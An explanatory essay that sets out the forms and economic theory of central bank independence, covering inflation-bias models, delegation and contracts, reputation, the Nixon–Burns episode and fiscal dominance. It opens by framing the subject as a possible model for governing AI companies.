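# Central bank independence and the governance of powerful technology companies

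## What central bank independence means

Central bank independence is the freedom of a central bank to set monetary policy without instructions from politicians or other interested parties. According to the ECB, the central bank of the euro area, almost all advanced economies and many emerging ones adopted it between the late 1970s and the early 2000s. Some people now ask whether a similar arrangement would suit the companies that build the most capable AI models. The question became public in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. TIME observed that the governance of AI companies had seemed an obscure subject until then. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, proposed that AI companies protect their internal safety teams much as American law protects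 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In July 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined the trust that appoints members of its board. Whether the comparison holds depends on what a central bank's independence consists of, which varies considerably between central banks.

### What a central bank decides

A central bank is the bank where commercial banks, and usually the government, keep their own accounts. Its best-known job is monetary policy, which in ordinary times means choosing one short-term interest rate. In Britain this is Bank Rate, the interest rate the Bank of England pays commercial banks on the money they hold there. It was 4% in November 2026, according to the Bank of England's *Why have interest rates gone up in the UK?* (2026).

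Only banks receive Bank Rate, but it affects the interest rates everyone else faces. No bank will lend overnight for less than it can earn by leaving its money at the central bank, so Bank Rate sets a minimum for the rates that banks charge one another. A lender pricing a two-year mortgage starts with the overnight rates it expects over those two years and adds a margin for risk. Longer-term rates can therefore move before Bank Rate does. *About a rate of (general) interest* (Burr and Willems, 2024), an account of the Bank of England staff's view, gives the example of the six months from December 2021, when Bank Rate rose by just under one percentage point and longer-term rates rose by nearly 1.7, partly because traders expected more rises.

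More expensive credit then reduces spending. British borrowers cut their spending by about £50 for every £100 increase in their mortgage payments. Savers gain from higher interest rates but are less likely to spend the extra money. Firms put off buying machinery. House and share prices tend to fall, which makes their owners less willing to spend. The pound tends to rise, which makes imports cheaper and British exports more expensive. Firms with fewer customers hire fewer people and find it harder to raise prices. With more people looking for work, wages grow more slowly.

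A cut in interest rates raises employment only because prices and wages adjust slowly. If every shop and employer could reset them at once, prices would rise enough to cancel the extra spending, and nobody would produce or hire more. Burr and Willems report that about a fifth of British prices changed in any given month before the pandemic, and that employers typically reset wages once a year. A central bank can therefore influence jobs and output, but only until prices adjust. The San Francisco Fed's *How does monetary policy affect the U.S. economy?* explains that if a central bank keeps trying to hold rates low, it ends up with higher inflation and no permanent gain in employment.

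Beliefs about inflation also matter because borrowers care about the real interest rate, which is the quoted rate minus expected inflation. A car loan at 8% is a bargain when people expect prices to rise by 10% a year and expensive when they expect 2%. A central bank can move quoted rates directly, but it can only influence what people expect.

The full effects of a change in interest rates take a year or more to arrive. Burr and Willems use British data from 1997 to 2019 to estimate the effects of an unexpected rise of one percentage point in Bank Rate. At their greatest, the effects are a price level 0.3% lower after about a year, unemployment half a percentage point higher after about a year and a half, and national output 1.3% lower after about two years. Other British studies they collect put the fall in prices as high as 1%. The San Francisco Fed gives wide ranges for the delay, three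 months to two years for output and one to three years or more for inflation, so the two accounts differ on whether output or prices move first. The delay is hard to estimate partly because firms may adjust their prices as soon as they expect weaker demand, or may wait until they see it. Mann (2023), in *Expectations, lags, and the transmission of monetary policy*, a speech from her time on the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, called the usual figure of 18 to 24 months "a sort of folk wisdom" and warned that past estimates strictly hold only for the period they come from.

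Central bankers have to act on forecasts, because if they wait until inflation shows up in the figures, it will already have gathered momentum, and bringing it down will put more people out of work. The Bank of England was in this position in late 2026. Inflation was 3.5% in September, war in the Middle East had raised energy prices, and the Bank expected inflation of about 5% by mid-2027. The Bank could not change the world price of oil, but it raised its interest rate to keep higher energy prices from causing a lasting round of wage and price rises. Nobody can check that judgement against results for a year or so.

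### The aim and the means

The standard vocabulary comes from *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, a 1994 conference paper by Debelle and Fischer. A central bank has goal independence if it is free to choose the final aims of monetary policy, for instance by deciding that steady output matters more than stable prices. It has instrument independence if it is free to choose how to reach its aims, even when someone else chose them. Their example was New Zealand, where a contract with the government fixed the central bank's goals precisely but left the methods to the bank. A central bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a stated rate would have neither kind of independence. In the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, Debelle later summed up their preference as "goal dependence", meaning that the central bank should not choose its own aims.

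The Bank of England fits the New Zealand pattern. The government sets a 2% inflation target, and a committee of nine sets the interest rate. The ECB has more discretion. A European Union treaty makes price stability its goal, but the ECB decides which price index to use and what inflation rate counts as price stability.

The Federal Reserve is harder to classify. Congress has told it to pursue "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates" without attaching numbers to these goals. According to the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy*, the 2% inflation figure is the rate-setting committee's own judgement of what best fits those goals, and the committee sets no fixed goal for employment. The Fed describes itself as having operational independence in pursuing goals that Congress specifies. Walsh (2005), in *Central bank independence*, argues that it also has a high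 level of goal independence, because it has to decide what the law's vague terms mean in practice. Walsh's view is more convincing, because Congress named goals that can conflict and didn't weight them, which leaves the committee to choose between them.

Palley (2019), in *Central Bank Independence*, goes further and calls it a myth that a government can set the goals and leave a central bank to carry them out neutrally. An episode in Debelle and Fischer's own paper lends this some support. By 1991 Germany's Bundesbank knew that it faced rising inflation. It could have prevented some of that inflation by raising short-term rates to, say, 15%, which would have reduced output, but it chose to go more slowly. An inflation target alone does not determine how fast to return to it, and the speed affects how many people lose their jobs. So even a central bank with only instrument independence makes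 choices about who is made worse off. The distinction between goal and instrument independence is still useful as one of degree, because when a government has published a target of 2%, outsiders can at least see when the central bank misses it.

### People, budget and operations

A central bank's freedom to set interest rates is worth little if the government can replace its decision makers, cut off its funds or order it to lend. Independence of personnel concerns who appoints the decision makers, how long they serve, and on what grounds anyone can dismiss them. Independence of budget concerns whether the bank has to ask politicians for its running costs. The Federal Reserve does not; it covers them with interest from the government securities it owns, as Caputo notes. Operational independence means that ministers cannot vote on the rate or give orders about it, and that the bank need not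 finance the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* lists the power to refuse such finance as one of three main aspects of independence, but notes that economists have no consistent definition.

Of the three, the British government has the most direct control over appointments. It chooses, directly or through the Crown, all but one of the nine people who set Bank Rate. In the United States, the president nominates the Federal Reserve's governors and the Senate confirms them, but five of the twelve votes on interest rates belong to the presidents of regional Reserve Banks. Regional boards pick those presidents, subject to the governors' approval (Kohn, 2026). At the ECB, the governors of the national central banks vote alongside a small executive board, so no single government chooses more than a small share of the voters.

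The ECB also has the firmest legal footing. One article of the EU treaty protects its independence and another forbids it to finance governments directly (Lastra, *Central Banking in a Time of Crisis*, 2025). Changing either requires the agreement of every member state, whereas Congress and the British Parliament can amend their central bank laws by ordinary legislation. For this reason Schnabel, speaking as a member of the ECB's board, called its autonomy "uniquely fortified" in *The Quiet Erosion of Central Bank Independence*. Countries that want to adopt the euro must bring their own laws into line, and the ECB's *Convergence Report, June 2026* examined five of them on this point.

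A central bank's independence in practice can differ from its independence in law. Walsh warns that the gap may be wide where the rule of law is weak, so researchers who study developing countries often ignore the statute and measure how quickly central bank governors lose their jobs. They treat high turnover as a sign of political interference, but it is an imperfect one, since a government may also dismiss a governor who has failed to control inflation.

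Rich countries have the same problem in a milder form. Presidents Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon both privately put heavy pressure on Federal Reserve chairs, despite the Fed's legal protections. Kohn concludes that independence depends on norms as much as on laws, above all the norm that no one should be dismissed over a policy disagreement. In May 2026, he judged the threats to the Fed to be the worst since 1951, when an agreement with the Treasury ended the Fed's wartime job of holding down the government's borrowing costs.

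### Secrecy, accountability and ownership

A central bank can be open about its decisions and still be independent. Before 1994, the Federal Reserve did not announce its interest-rate decisions when it made them, and traders had to infer them from the markets. It has since begun to explain its decisions, publish forecasts and hold regular press conferences, without giving up any of its freedom to set the rate.

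An independent central bank must still answer for its results. *Central Bank Independence* (Wilkins, 2026) includes accountability in its definition of independence, which is operational freedom to pursue a clear mandate from the public and "not a technocratic blank cheque". Politicians hold the bank to account by asking for reasons after it acts and, over the years, by changing its membership through appointments, rather than by telling it beforehand what to do. A clear mandate makes it easier to ask for those reasons. *Goals and Rules in Central Bank Design* (Walsh, 2015) traces the practice of setting goals for which central banks are accountable back to a 1989 New Zealand law. However, Debelle and Fischer thought that the Bundesbank had the clearer mandate but that the Federal Reserve came closer to being accountable.

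Courts also act as a check, more so on the ECB than on the Federal Reserve. American courts have declined to review monetary policy decisions since a 1929 ruling. Lastra explains that the EU's Court of Justice reviews whether the ECB has stayed within its mandate, but does not substitute its own judgement on policy for the ECB's.

Independence is also separate from private ownership. The Bank of England began in 1694 as a private company created to lend to the government, and it remained privately owned until 1946. It gained control over interest rates only in 1997, after half a century of state ownership. In the United States, commercial banks hold the shares of the regional Reserve Banks, but they cannot sell them, and the shares give them no vote on interest rates. If they had a vote, the banks would be setting a price from which they profit, which would make them the kind of interested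 party that the definition of independence excludes.

### The parts of a company

Shareholders in an ordinary company have the control that a central bank's shareholders lack. Each share normally carries a vote and a claim on the profits. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the business day to day. Shareholders do not usually give directors orders on particular decisions, but directors do owe legal duties. In the United States, these are chiefly a duty of care, to inform themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own.

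A controlling shareholder has enough votes to decide who sits on a company's board. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is also its controlling shareholder, through shares that carry ten votes each. This makes it hard for the board to dismiss him, because he can replace its members.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, all departed from the ordinary corporate form early on, which Fan and Nguyen trace to concerns about AI safety. A recurring choice among them is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and so is the company through which OpenAI now does business. Delaware law, which governs both, also requires directors to weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, but it does not specify how much weight to give each interest. In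 that respect, the directors' mandate resembles the Federal Reserve's more than the Bank of England's, since it has several aims and no numerical target. Shareholders still elect the directors unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue over how the directors balance these interests, so members of the public who stand to lose from a decision cannot challenge it this way.

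## The problem of keeping a promise on inflation

The main economic argument for keeping interest rates away from politicians is that they have trouble making a believable promise of low inflation. A government may sincerely want low inflation and announce it, then find a year later that it would do better to allow a little more. If the public can see this coming, nobody believes the announcement. Economists call it time inconsistency when someone later gains by departing from a plan that was best when they announced it.

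Kydland and Prescott set out the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which helped win them the 2004 Nobel prize in economics. Their plainest example is a flood plain where nobody should build, but where the government should protect any houses that do get built with dams and levees. The government can announce that it will never pay for flood defences, but people who expect it to pay will build anyway, and once they have built, it will pay. A law against building there would have left society better off.

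Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented a product, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but a government that cancelled patents for that reason would soon see few new inventions. Hardly anyone proposes doing this because the mistake is so obvious. Kydland and Prescott thought economists were making the same mistake about inflation when they advised governments to choose whatever policy looked best in the current situation. In their model, a government that follows this advice every year ends up with too much inflation and no less unemployment.

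In Kydland and Prescott's argument, the problem arises even though the government shares the public's aims, considers the whole future, and knows how large the effects of its decisions will be and when they will arrive. Milton Friedman had already called for a fixed policy rule, arguing that policymakers lack this knowledge. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households. It arises because people decide what to do today partly on the basis of what they expect the government to do next year. By next year those decisions are in the past, and the government has no reason to take its influence on them into account.

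### The model

Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, worked out the inflation case in detail. The version below, common in textbooks, uses output where they used unemployment. It has one equation for how the economy behaves and one for what people dislike. The first is

y = a(π − πᵉ)

where y is output, in per cent above or below its normal level, π is inflation, and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they agreed wages. The number a measures how strongly output responds to a surprise. If workers accept a 2% pay rise because they expect 2% inflation, and prices then rise by 4%, their employers find labour cheap and hire more of it. Had everyone expected 4%, wages would have gone up by 4% as well and nobody would have hired more. Only unexpected inflation raises output.

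The second equation gives society's loss, a score in which lower is better:

L = ½[λ(y − k)² + π²]

The loss rises with inflation and with any gap between actual output and the level policymakers want, which is k per cent above normal. It rises faster as either one grows. The weight λ measures how much output matters relative to inflation.

If normal output were also the best output, k would be zero and the government would have no reason to create surprise inflation. Barro and Gordon assume that normal output is too low, because income tax and unemployment benefits discourage some work that would have been worth doing. The public would therefore welcome the extra output as much as its politicians would. Barro and Gordon's later paper, *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983), adds a motive unrelated to jobs. A government that owes fixed sums of money gains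 when unexpected inflation makes those sums worth less. American public debt was about $1 trillion in 1981, so each percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government, more than the $8 billion that the Federal Reserve raised that year by creating money.

Barro and Gordon's model has to assume that inflation is costly, because otherwise the government would have no reason to stop raising it. Yet they concede that although people generally regard inflation as very costly, economists have not convincingly explained why.

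The argument also assumes that the public understands what the government is doing. Kydland and Prescott assumed that people's forecasts of inflation are right on average, and acknowledged that economists still disputed this. Their general point requires only that people have some idea of how policy will respond to events.

The last assumption is that nothing binds the government to what it announced. It chooses inflation afresh each year, after people have formed their expectations. (Barro and Gordon simplify by letting the policymaker pick inflation directly instead of through an interest rate.) When the government makes its choice, πᵉ is a fixed number that it can no longer affect. One more point of inflation raises output by a, which lowers the loss by λa(k − y), while the inflation itself raises the loss by π. The government stops where the two are equal, at π = λa(k − y). But the public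 can do the same sum. It forecasts inflation correctly, so there is no surprise, y is zero, and inflation is

π = λak

Inflation bias is the extra inflation that results when the public expects policymakers to give in to the temptation to inflate. It brings no benefit, because output stays at its normal level.

This example uses a = 1, λ = 0.5 and k = 4. If people believe the government's promise of zero inflation and the government keeps it, output is normal and the loss is ½ × 0.5 × 4² = 4. If people believe the promise but the government breaks it, its best choice is inflation of 1.33, which raises output by 1.33 and reduces the loss to 2.67. Breaking the promise therefore leaves both the government and the public better off, as long as the public doesn't expect it.

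That outcome can't last. If people expect inflation of 1.33, the government's best choice rises to 1.78, and if they expect that, it rises to 1.93. The process ends when inflation reaches 2, where a further surprise would do as much harm as good. Output is then normal, and the loss is 6.

A reformer who takes over at that point can't simply end the inflation. If people expect inflation of 2 and the government delivers zero, output falls 2 below normal and the loss for that year is 9. Delivering the inflation people already expect causes a smaller loss, so even a government that regrets the situation will tend to do it.

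Barro and Gordon meant this as a description of real governments as well as a warning. The bias rises with anything that makes surprise inflation more attractive, which in their account includes recessions, wars and a large public debt. They used this to explain why American inflation had risen along with the normal rate of unemployment over the previous 10 to 15 years.

### Choosing a different decision maker

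A binding rule of zero inflation brings the loss back to 4, but a rule can become wrong when the world changes. Rogoff (2021), in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, gives the example of Friedman, who wanted to write fixed growth of the money supply into the American constitution. Friedman did not foresee that changes in payment systems would make the demand for money extremely unstable. If his rule had been adopted, the country would have been stuck with it.

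An earlier paper, *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff 1985), proposed delegation, or handing the decision to someone whose aims differ from one's own. Suppose the government appoints a central banker who weighs inflation twice as heavily as society does and then doesn't interfere. The same calculation as before gives inflation of λak/2, which is 1. Society's loss, measured by its own weights, falls from 6 to 4.5 without a written rule.

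The drawback appears when something unexpected happens to the economy. Suppose that each year, after people have agreed wages, bad luck lowers output by 3 points or good luck raises it by 3, with equal odds, and that the decision maker sees which has happened before acting. After bad luck, a government with society's own weights would accept one extra point of inflation to recover one point of output. The conservative central banker would accept only 0.6 points of extra inflation, recovering less output. Under a strict rule of zero inflation, output falls by the full 3 points.

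| Arrangement | Average inflation | Inflation after bad luck | Output after bad luck | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government chooses each year | 2 | 3 | −2 | 7.5 |
| Strict rule of zero inflation | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6.25 |
| Conservative central banker | 1 | 1.6 | −2.4 | 6.12 |
| Central banker under Walsh's contract | 0 | 1 | −2 | 5.5 |

The conservative central banker only narrowly beats the strict rule here. With shocks of 2 instead of 3, the strict rule would do better, because flexibility is worth less when shocks are smaller. For the economy in the table, the best conservative central banker would weigh inflation about 3.6 times as heavily as society does, which brings the average loss down to 5.96. This fits Rogoff's general result that the ideal weight is large but finite. A central banker who cared only about inflation would behave exactly like the strict rule.

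Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, found a way to avoid the trade-off, at least in theory. The government appoints a central banker who shares society's aims and imposes a penalty for each point of inflation. In the example, the right penalty is 2 per point. When people expect zero inflation and output is normal, the first bit of surprise inflation brings a gain at a rate of λak, which is also 2, so the penalty exactly cancels the temptation. Because the penalty is the same for every point, it does not change how strongly the central banker reacts to shocks. Average inflation is zero, the response to shocks is the one society wants, and the average loss is the lowest in the table. Walsh showed that this works even if the central bank knows things about the economy that the government doesn't.

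But governments don't write such contracts. *The independence of Central Banks, a reductio ad impossibile* (Pohoață, Diaconașu and Negru, 2023), a polemic against the whole literature, objects that "no one has seen such a contract". The objection is reasonable, since New Zealand's agreement with its central bank, the nearest well-known case, did not set a penalty for each percentage point of inflation. A government that cares about its own cost under the contract would also set the penalty too low, which would leave part of the inflation bias in place.

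Svensson showed in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* (1995) that an inflation target can do the same job. If the government sets a target of −2% for a central banker who weighs inflation against unemployment as society does, and the temptation to inflate adds 2 points, inflation averages zero and the bank still responds correctly to shocks. The government has to set the target below the inflation it wants and rely on the bank to overshoot. This result weakens when a rise in unemployment tends to persist from one year to the next, because the temptation then changes in size over time and a fixed target no longer offsets it.

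Lohmann (1992) took Rogoff's central banker and added an override, a defined procedure by which the government can set aside the central banker's decision. Using it costs the government something. Suppose people expect inflation of 1 and an override costs 1, in the same units as the loss. In a calm year the government would gain only 0.33 by imposing its own choice, so it leaves the central banker alone. If output falls by 3 the gain is 0.85, which is still too little. If a disaster cuts output by 10, the gain is 3 and the government would step in. The central banker can see this as well as anyone. Left alone, he or she would let inflation rise to 3, and the government would want 5. So the central banker goes to about 3.8, which is just enough to make an override not worth its cost. The government gets a larger response in the emergency without using its power. (These figures assume that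 disasters are too rare to affect what people expect.)

The penalty for using the override must be neither too small nor too large. If it were below 0.33, the government could gain by using the override in calm years, people would expect that, and inflation would drift back towards 2. If it were enormous, the country would have Rogoff's central banker whatever the conditions. Rogoff now puts more emphasis on such escape clauses than on strict rules. He thinks central banks' failure to use one quickly in 2008 made the recession deeper and longer.

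### Whether the government can take the power back

All these remedies depend on the government to leave the arrangement alone, but the government is the party that could not keep its promise. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, argues that contracts between governments and central banks therefore do not remove the motive for breaking promises: "they merely relocate it." For example, suppose that Walsh's contract is in force and people expect zero inflation. If the government secretly waives the penalty, the central banker will choose inflation of 1.33 and society's loss will drop from 4 to 2.67. The government gains 1.33 by not enforcing its contract, the same amount it would have gained by breaking its own promise.

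Rogoff met the same objection when he tried to publish the conservative central banker paper in the 1980s. Referees told him that an independent central bank was a "superficial veil" that a government could strip away whenever convenient. He replies that institutions create frictions, which may be enough to deter a government. In the example, they must impose a loss of more than 1.33 on a government that takes the power back. A law that takes a parliamentary majority and a public row to repeal might do that, but one that a minister could suspend with a telephone call would not.

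Repeal is slow and public, which is a better reply than the damage the row would do to the government. The government gains only if it surprises people who have already agreed their wages, and British wage deals typically last a year. If a bill to take over the central bank spends a year in parliament, workers will have asked for higher pay before it passes. The government will then control monetary policy in a country that already expects inflation of 2, and its loss will be 6 instead of the 2.67 it hoped for. The delay can therefore remove the gain even if repeal does the government no other harm.

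This answers McCallum's objection only in the case of open repeal. A government that pressures a governor in private, or fills a vacancy with someone compliant, may still produce surprise inflation. McCallum is right that delegation cannot create commitment where none existed. It replaces a promise about inflation, which a government can break quietly, with a promise about who sets monetary policy, which is harder to break unnoticed. How much harder depends on details of law and politics that are not in the model.

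### Reputation

A government might also keep its promise so that people will believe it again. In Barro and Gordon's 1983 model, people trust the government as long as it does what they expected. If it cheats, it gains now but faces a penalty next year, when people expect the worst. After that year, they trust it again.

In the example, a government gains 1.33 by breaking a promise of zero inflation. The penalty is the difference between the losses in a year of lost trust and a year of kept promises, 6 − 4 = 2, but it comes a year later. A government that values next year's losses at two thirds or more of this year's will therefore keep the promise without outside help. One that values them at half can credibly promise inflation of about 0.3. If a government expects to leave office soon and values them at a quarter, the lowest promise people would believe is 0.9. Reputation is less effective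 in Barro and Gordon's own version, which assumes that the benefit of a surprise rises in a straight line. This makes the gain and the penalty the same size, and because the penalty comes later, zero inflation is never quite credible. Barro and Gordon note that this result depends on their choice of cost function.

So reputation can partly replace delegation, and a patient decision maker may not need much else. But it has weaknesses that a statute lacks. The theory does not determine how long the public will distrust a government that breaks its promise. Longer distrust supports lower inflation, and different lengths are consistent with everyone behaving sensibly. Barro and Gordon admitted that they had no satisfactory way to choose between the resulting inflation outcomes. Reputation also fails if everyone knows when the game will end. In the last year there is no future trust to protect,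 so the government will cheat, people will expect it to, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier year. Reputation can fail too when a government stops caring much about the future, as in Barro and Gordon's example of war.

Patience depends partly on institutions. A finance minister facing an election has less reason to protect next year's credibility than an official who has a long term and does not answer to voters. On this view, delegation and reputation work together, because an independent central bank gives the job to someone who will still be in office when the penalty for breaking the promise arrives.

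### Whether central bankers want to surprise anyone

The model may also be wrong about what central bankers want. Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, has argued that they do not try to push output up by surprising the public. In *Monetary Policy Today*, Blinder (2006) declares the debate over inflation bias finished, "although others may disagree". In his standard description of a central bank's aims, the bank tries to keep unemployment at its normal rate, not below it. In the model, this means k is zero, so there is no inflation bias.

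McCallum also objects to economists' presumption that a central bank without a binding commitment must behave as the model predicts. He argues that a central bank can respond fully to booms and slumps and still keep inflation at the desired average. It can act as it would under Walsh's contract even when no contract exists.

Barro and Gordon would answer that the public needs a reason to believe this. People won't keep expecting zero inflation from someone they know would gain by delivering more. That is a fair answer when k is 4, but it doesn't apply if the central banker has no wish for extra output and the public knows it.

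The British government wants inflation of 2% and sets a target of 2%. By Svensson's reasoning, it should set a lower target if it expects the Bank of England to give in to temptation, so it evidently doesn't expect that. This is some evidence for Blinder's view, but it comes from a country that had already taken the decision away from ministers. Blinder's observation is about central bankers, most of them independent, and is weak evidence of what politicians would do with the same power. If politicians want k = 4 and central bankers want k = 0, delegation has solved the problem, and we would expect central bankers to report that they feel no temptation.

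The inflation bias can also return when k is zero. Blinder asks why a central bank should treat unusually low unemployment as a loss. American unemployment fell to 3.9% in the late 1990s, and he doubts that the country suffered for it. Cukierman, in a 2004 paper that Blinder cites, gives a reason, which is that the bias comes back if the central bank minds high unemployment more than low. In the example, suppose good and bad luck are still 3, but the central banker wants only to prevent output from falling below normal. He or she raises inflation after bad luck to soften the fall, and leaves it at zero after good luck because there is nothing to correct. People can't know in advance which kind of year it will be, so they expect the average inflation rate, which is 0.6 even though the central banker never tried to push output above normal. Blinder accepts that this may be the best reason to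 penalise low unemployment too.

Events after 2006 have made the debate look less settled. Rogoff (2024) argues that the pandemic revived central bankers' "long-dormant preference for inflationary policies", which had been easy to resist while globalisation held prices down. *Changing Central Bank Pressures and Inflation* (Afrouzi, Halac, Rogoff and colleagues, 2024) makes a more general argument that when central banks have discretion, economic and political pressures can affect inflation over the long run. It argues that those pressures helped to lower inflation for four decades and now push it up, so offsetting them would take stronger independence or more credible policy on public debt. If this is right, inflation was low partly because central bankers had little temptation to raise it, and they took more credit than they deserved.

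None of this shows that more independence is always better for a central bank. Debelle and Fischer, who favoured independence, made that point about the theory in 1994. If people believe a central bank, it should be able to lower inflation without a big recession, because wages adjust as soon as it announces its intention. Debelle and Fischer were therefore puzzled that the Bundesbank, which supposedly had more credibility than almost any other central bank, had presided over two big recessions since 1980 to keep inflation low. Either it had less credibility than people thought, or wages and prices adjust slowly even when people believe the central bank.

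Monetary policy may also go wrong for reasons other than temptation. *Institutions for Monetary Stability* notes that Rogoff, Lohmann and Walsh all presume that the inflation bias is the central problem, while its own proposals give more weight to knowledge. If policymakers cause inflation because they misunderstand the economy, penalties and conservative appointments will not help much, and it matters more to put specialists in charge who can act quickly on new research. The paper would even let these specialists choose the goals of policy, with a board of trustees, picked by politicians, between them and the politicians. This case for independence demands more of central bankers than Kydland and Prescott's does, because they have to be right about the economy as well as resist pressure.

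## Who gains when money is kept cheap

Kydland and Prescott's argument applies even to a government that wants what the public wants. A simpler reason to keep some people from setting interest rates is that they would profit from setting them badly while others paid for it. Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people outside a decision and the decider doesn't count it. A president facing an election gains from a boom even if inflation follows. A treasury with large debts saves on interest when rates are low. Banks and their borrowers also have stakes, which often conflict.

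### Presidents before elections

In 1975 the Yale economist William Nordhaus formalized an old suspicion about politicians in a model of the political business cycle. Governments in his model care only about re-election. Voters dislike both unemployment and inflation, judge the government by how the economy has done, and forget quickly. Dubois (2016), in *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus*, sets out a simplified version with two years between elections. It differs from the model of inflation bias mainly in that people expect this year's inflation to be the same as last year's. A government can therefore create a boom in any year by letting inflation rise, but it causes a slump when it brings inflation down again.

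Suppose that each point of unexpected inflation raises output by one point, and that voters would like output 4 points above normal. Their discontent in any year is half the square of the shortfall from that level, plus twice the inflation rate. By election day, the year before counts for only half as much as the current one. If inflation starts at 4, the government does best with this pattern:

| | Inflation | Output | Discontent at the time | Discontent remembered on election day |
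|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year after an election | 2 | −2 | 22 | 11 |
| Election year | 4 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

If the government had kept inflation at 4 throughout, discontent would have been 16 in each year, or 32 in total. The total in the table is the same, so voters are no better off with the cycle. But on election day they would remember 24 points of discontent under steady inflation and only 21 under the cycle. The government gains because the slump comes in the first year, which voters have half forgotten by the election.

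Like any surprise inflation, the trick fails if people expect it. Later models by Rogoff and Anne Sibert replace the gullible voters with ones who reason well but learn only after a delay how competent a government is. A government therefore spends freely before an election to look competent. These models predict short-lived changes in taxes and benefits, though not at every election.

The American evidence fits occasional manipulation of the economy before elections better than a regular cycle. Nordhaus (1989), in *Alternative Approaches to the Political Business Cycle*, found only one unmistakable case in American budget policy, the election of 1972. Dwight Eisenhower in 1960 and Jimmy Carter in 1980 both declined to stimulate the economy, and their parties lost. Heckelman, in *Historical Political Business Cycles in the United States*, also finds generally weak evidence of a cycle, with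 the strongest from Richard Nixon's first term. Nordhaus found no bias towards incumbents or either party in the Federal Reserve's discount rate, the rate at which it lends to banks, between 1946 and 1988. He found, however, that the Fed had never changed the rate in the month before a presidential election since it opened in 1914.

### Nixon and Burns

Nixon had a personal reason to believe in the political business cycle before Nordhaus described it. In March 1960 Arthur Burns, an economist who studied booms and slumps, warned him that the economy was likely to weaken before November, and urged easier credit and more military spending. Eisenhower's cabinet rejected the advice. Nixon lost the election and blamed his defeat partly on rising unemployment. As president, he appointed Burns to chair the Fed. An aide recalled Nixon laughing about "the myth of the autonomous Fed" when the two men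 met after the announcement.

*How Richard Nixon Pressured Arthur Burns* (Abrams, 2006) transcribes the two men's conversations from the White House tapes. In October 1971 Burns told Nixon that banks already had plenty of money to lend and predicted a recovery. By 10 December unemployment had risen slightly to 6%, and Burns called Nixon to say that he had cut the discount rate to 4.5%, partly to signal to the rate-setting committee that he wanted more aggressive steps. Nixon was delighted and advised him to "kick 'em in the rump a little". Four days later the committee voted unanimously for easier money, though two members recorded their reluctance. Only four of the twelve regional Reserve Banks had adopted the lower discount rate by then.

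Nixon also used his power over appointments. On Christmas Eve his budget director, George Shultz, told him it had been useful to discuss with Burns how the president fills seats on the Fed's board, "so that he sees that he doesn't have complete control." Nixon's staff leaked a proposal to enlarge the board, which would have let him appoint a majority, and planted a false story that Burns had asked for a large pay rise. In February 1972 Nixon told Burns that he didn't care what the Fed did in April. Monetary policy works slowly, so anything the Fed did then would affect the economy only after the election. The economist Drechsel counted 160 contacts between Nixon and Fed officials in five and a half years, compared with six for Bill Clinton in eight years.

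Short-term market rates fell from 4.6% in December to 3.4% in February. The economy grew 7.7% in 1972, according to Abrams's figures, and Nixon won the election by a landslide. Wage and price controls held inflation down to 3.6% that year, but it rose to 9.6% in 1973 and 11.8% in 1974.

The tapes prove that Nixon applied pressure, but not that it changed Burns's mind. Burns had called for wage and price controls since May 1970, against the wishes of Nixon's own economic advisers. He may have believed that, with controls in place, easier money would create jobs without much inflation, and many reputable economists thought the economy had room to grow. Abrams concedes that the question may never be settled, but doubts that Burns would have been so eager without the political connection. The speed of the change supports that doubt, since a small rise in unemployment is a weak reason to go from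 calm to urgency in two months. Nixon and Burns can't be blamed for all of the inflation that followed, however, because the end of controls and a jump in oil prices also contributed.

### The treasury as debtor

A government with a large debt always has a reason to want low interest rates, whether or not an election is near. Under fiscal dominance, the government's need to borrow cheaply determines monetary policy. Sargent and Wallace (1981) explained in *Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic* how this can happen even if nobody threatens the central bank.

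Suppose a government spends more than it collects in taxes, year after year, and will not change. It can cover the gap only by borrowing from the public or by having the central bank create money. If the central bank creates less money to reduce inflation, the government has to borrow more. When the interest rate on the debt is higher than the economy's growth rate, the debt grows faster than the economy. Eventually lenders will not hold any more of it. The central bank then has to create enough money to cover both the original gap and the interest on a larger debt, so inflation ends up higher than if the bank had never tried to reduce it.

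Suppose a government's debt equals one year's national income, the interest rate is 2 points above growth, and the budget deficit before interest is 1% of national income. Creating money worth 3% of national income each year would keep the debt from growing relative to the economy. If the central bank refuses to create any for ten years, the debt reaches 133% of national income, and keeping it there then requires creating money worth nearly 3.7% of national income each year. If people hold money worth a fifth of national income, the money supply then has to grow by about 18% a year, instead of the 15% needed without the delay. People who foresee this may start to spend their money sooner, which can raise inflation even while the central bank is still refusing to create money.

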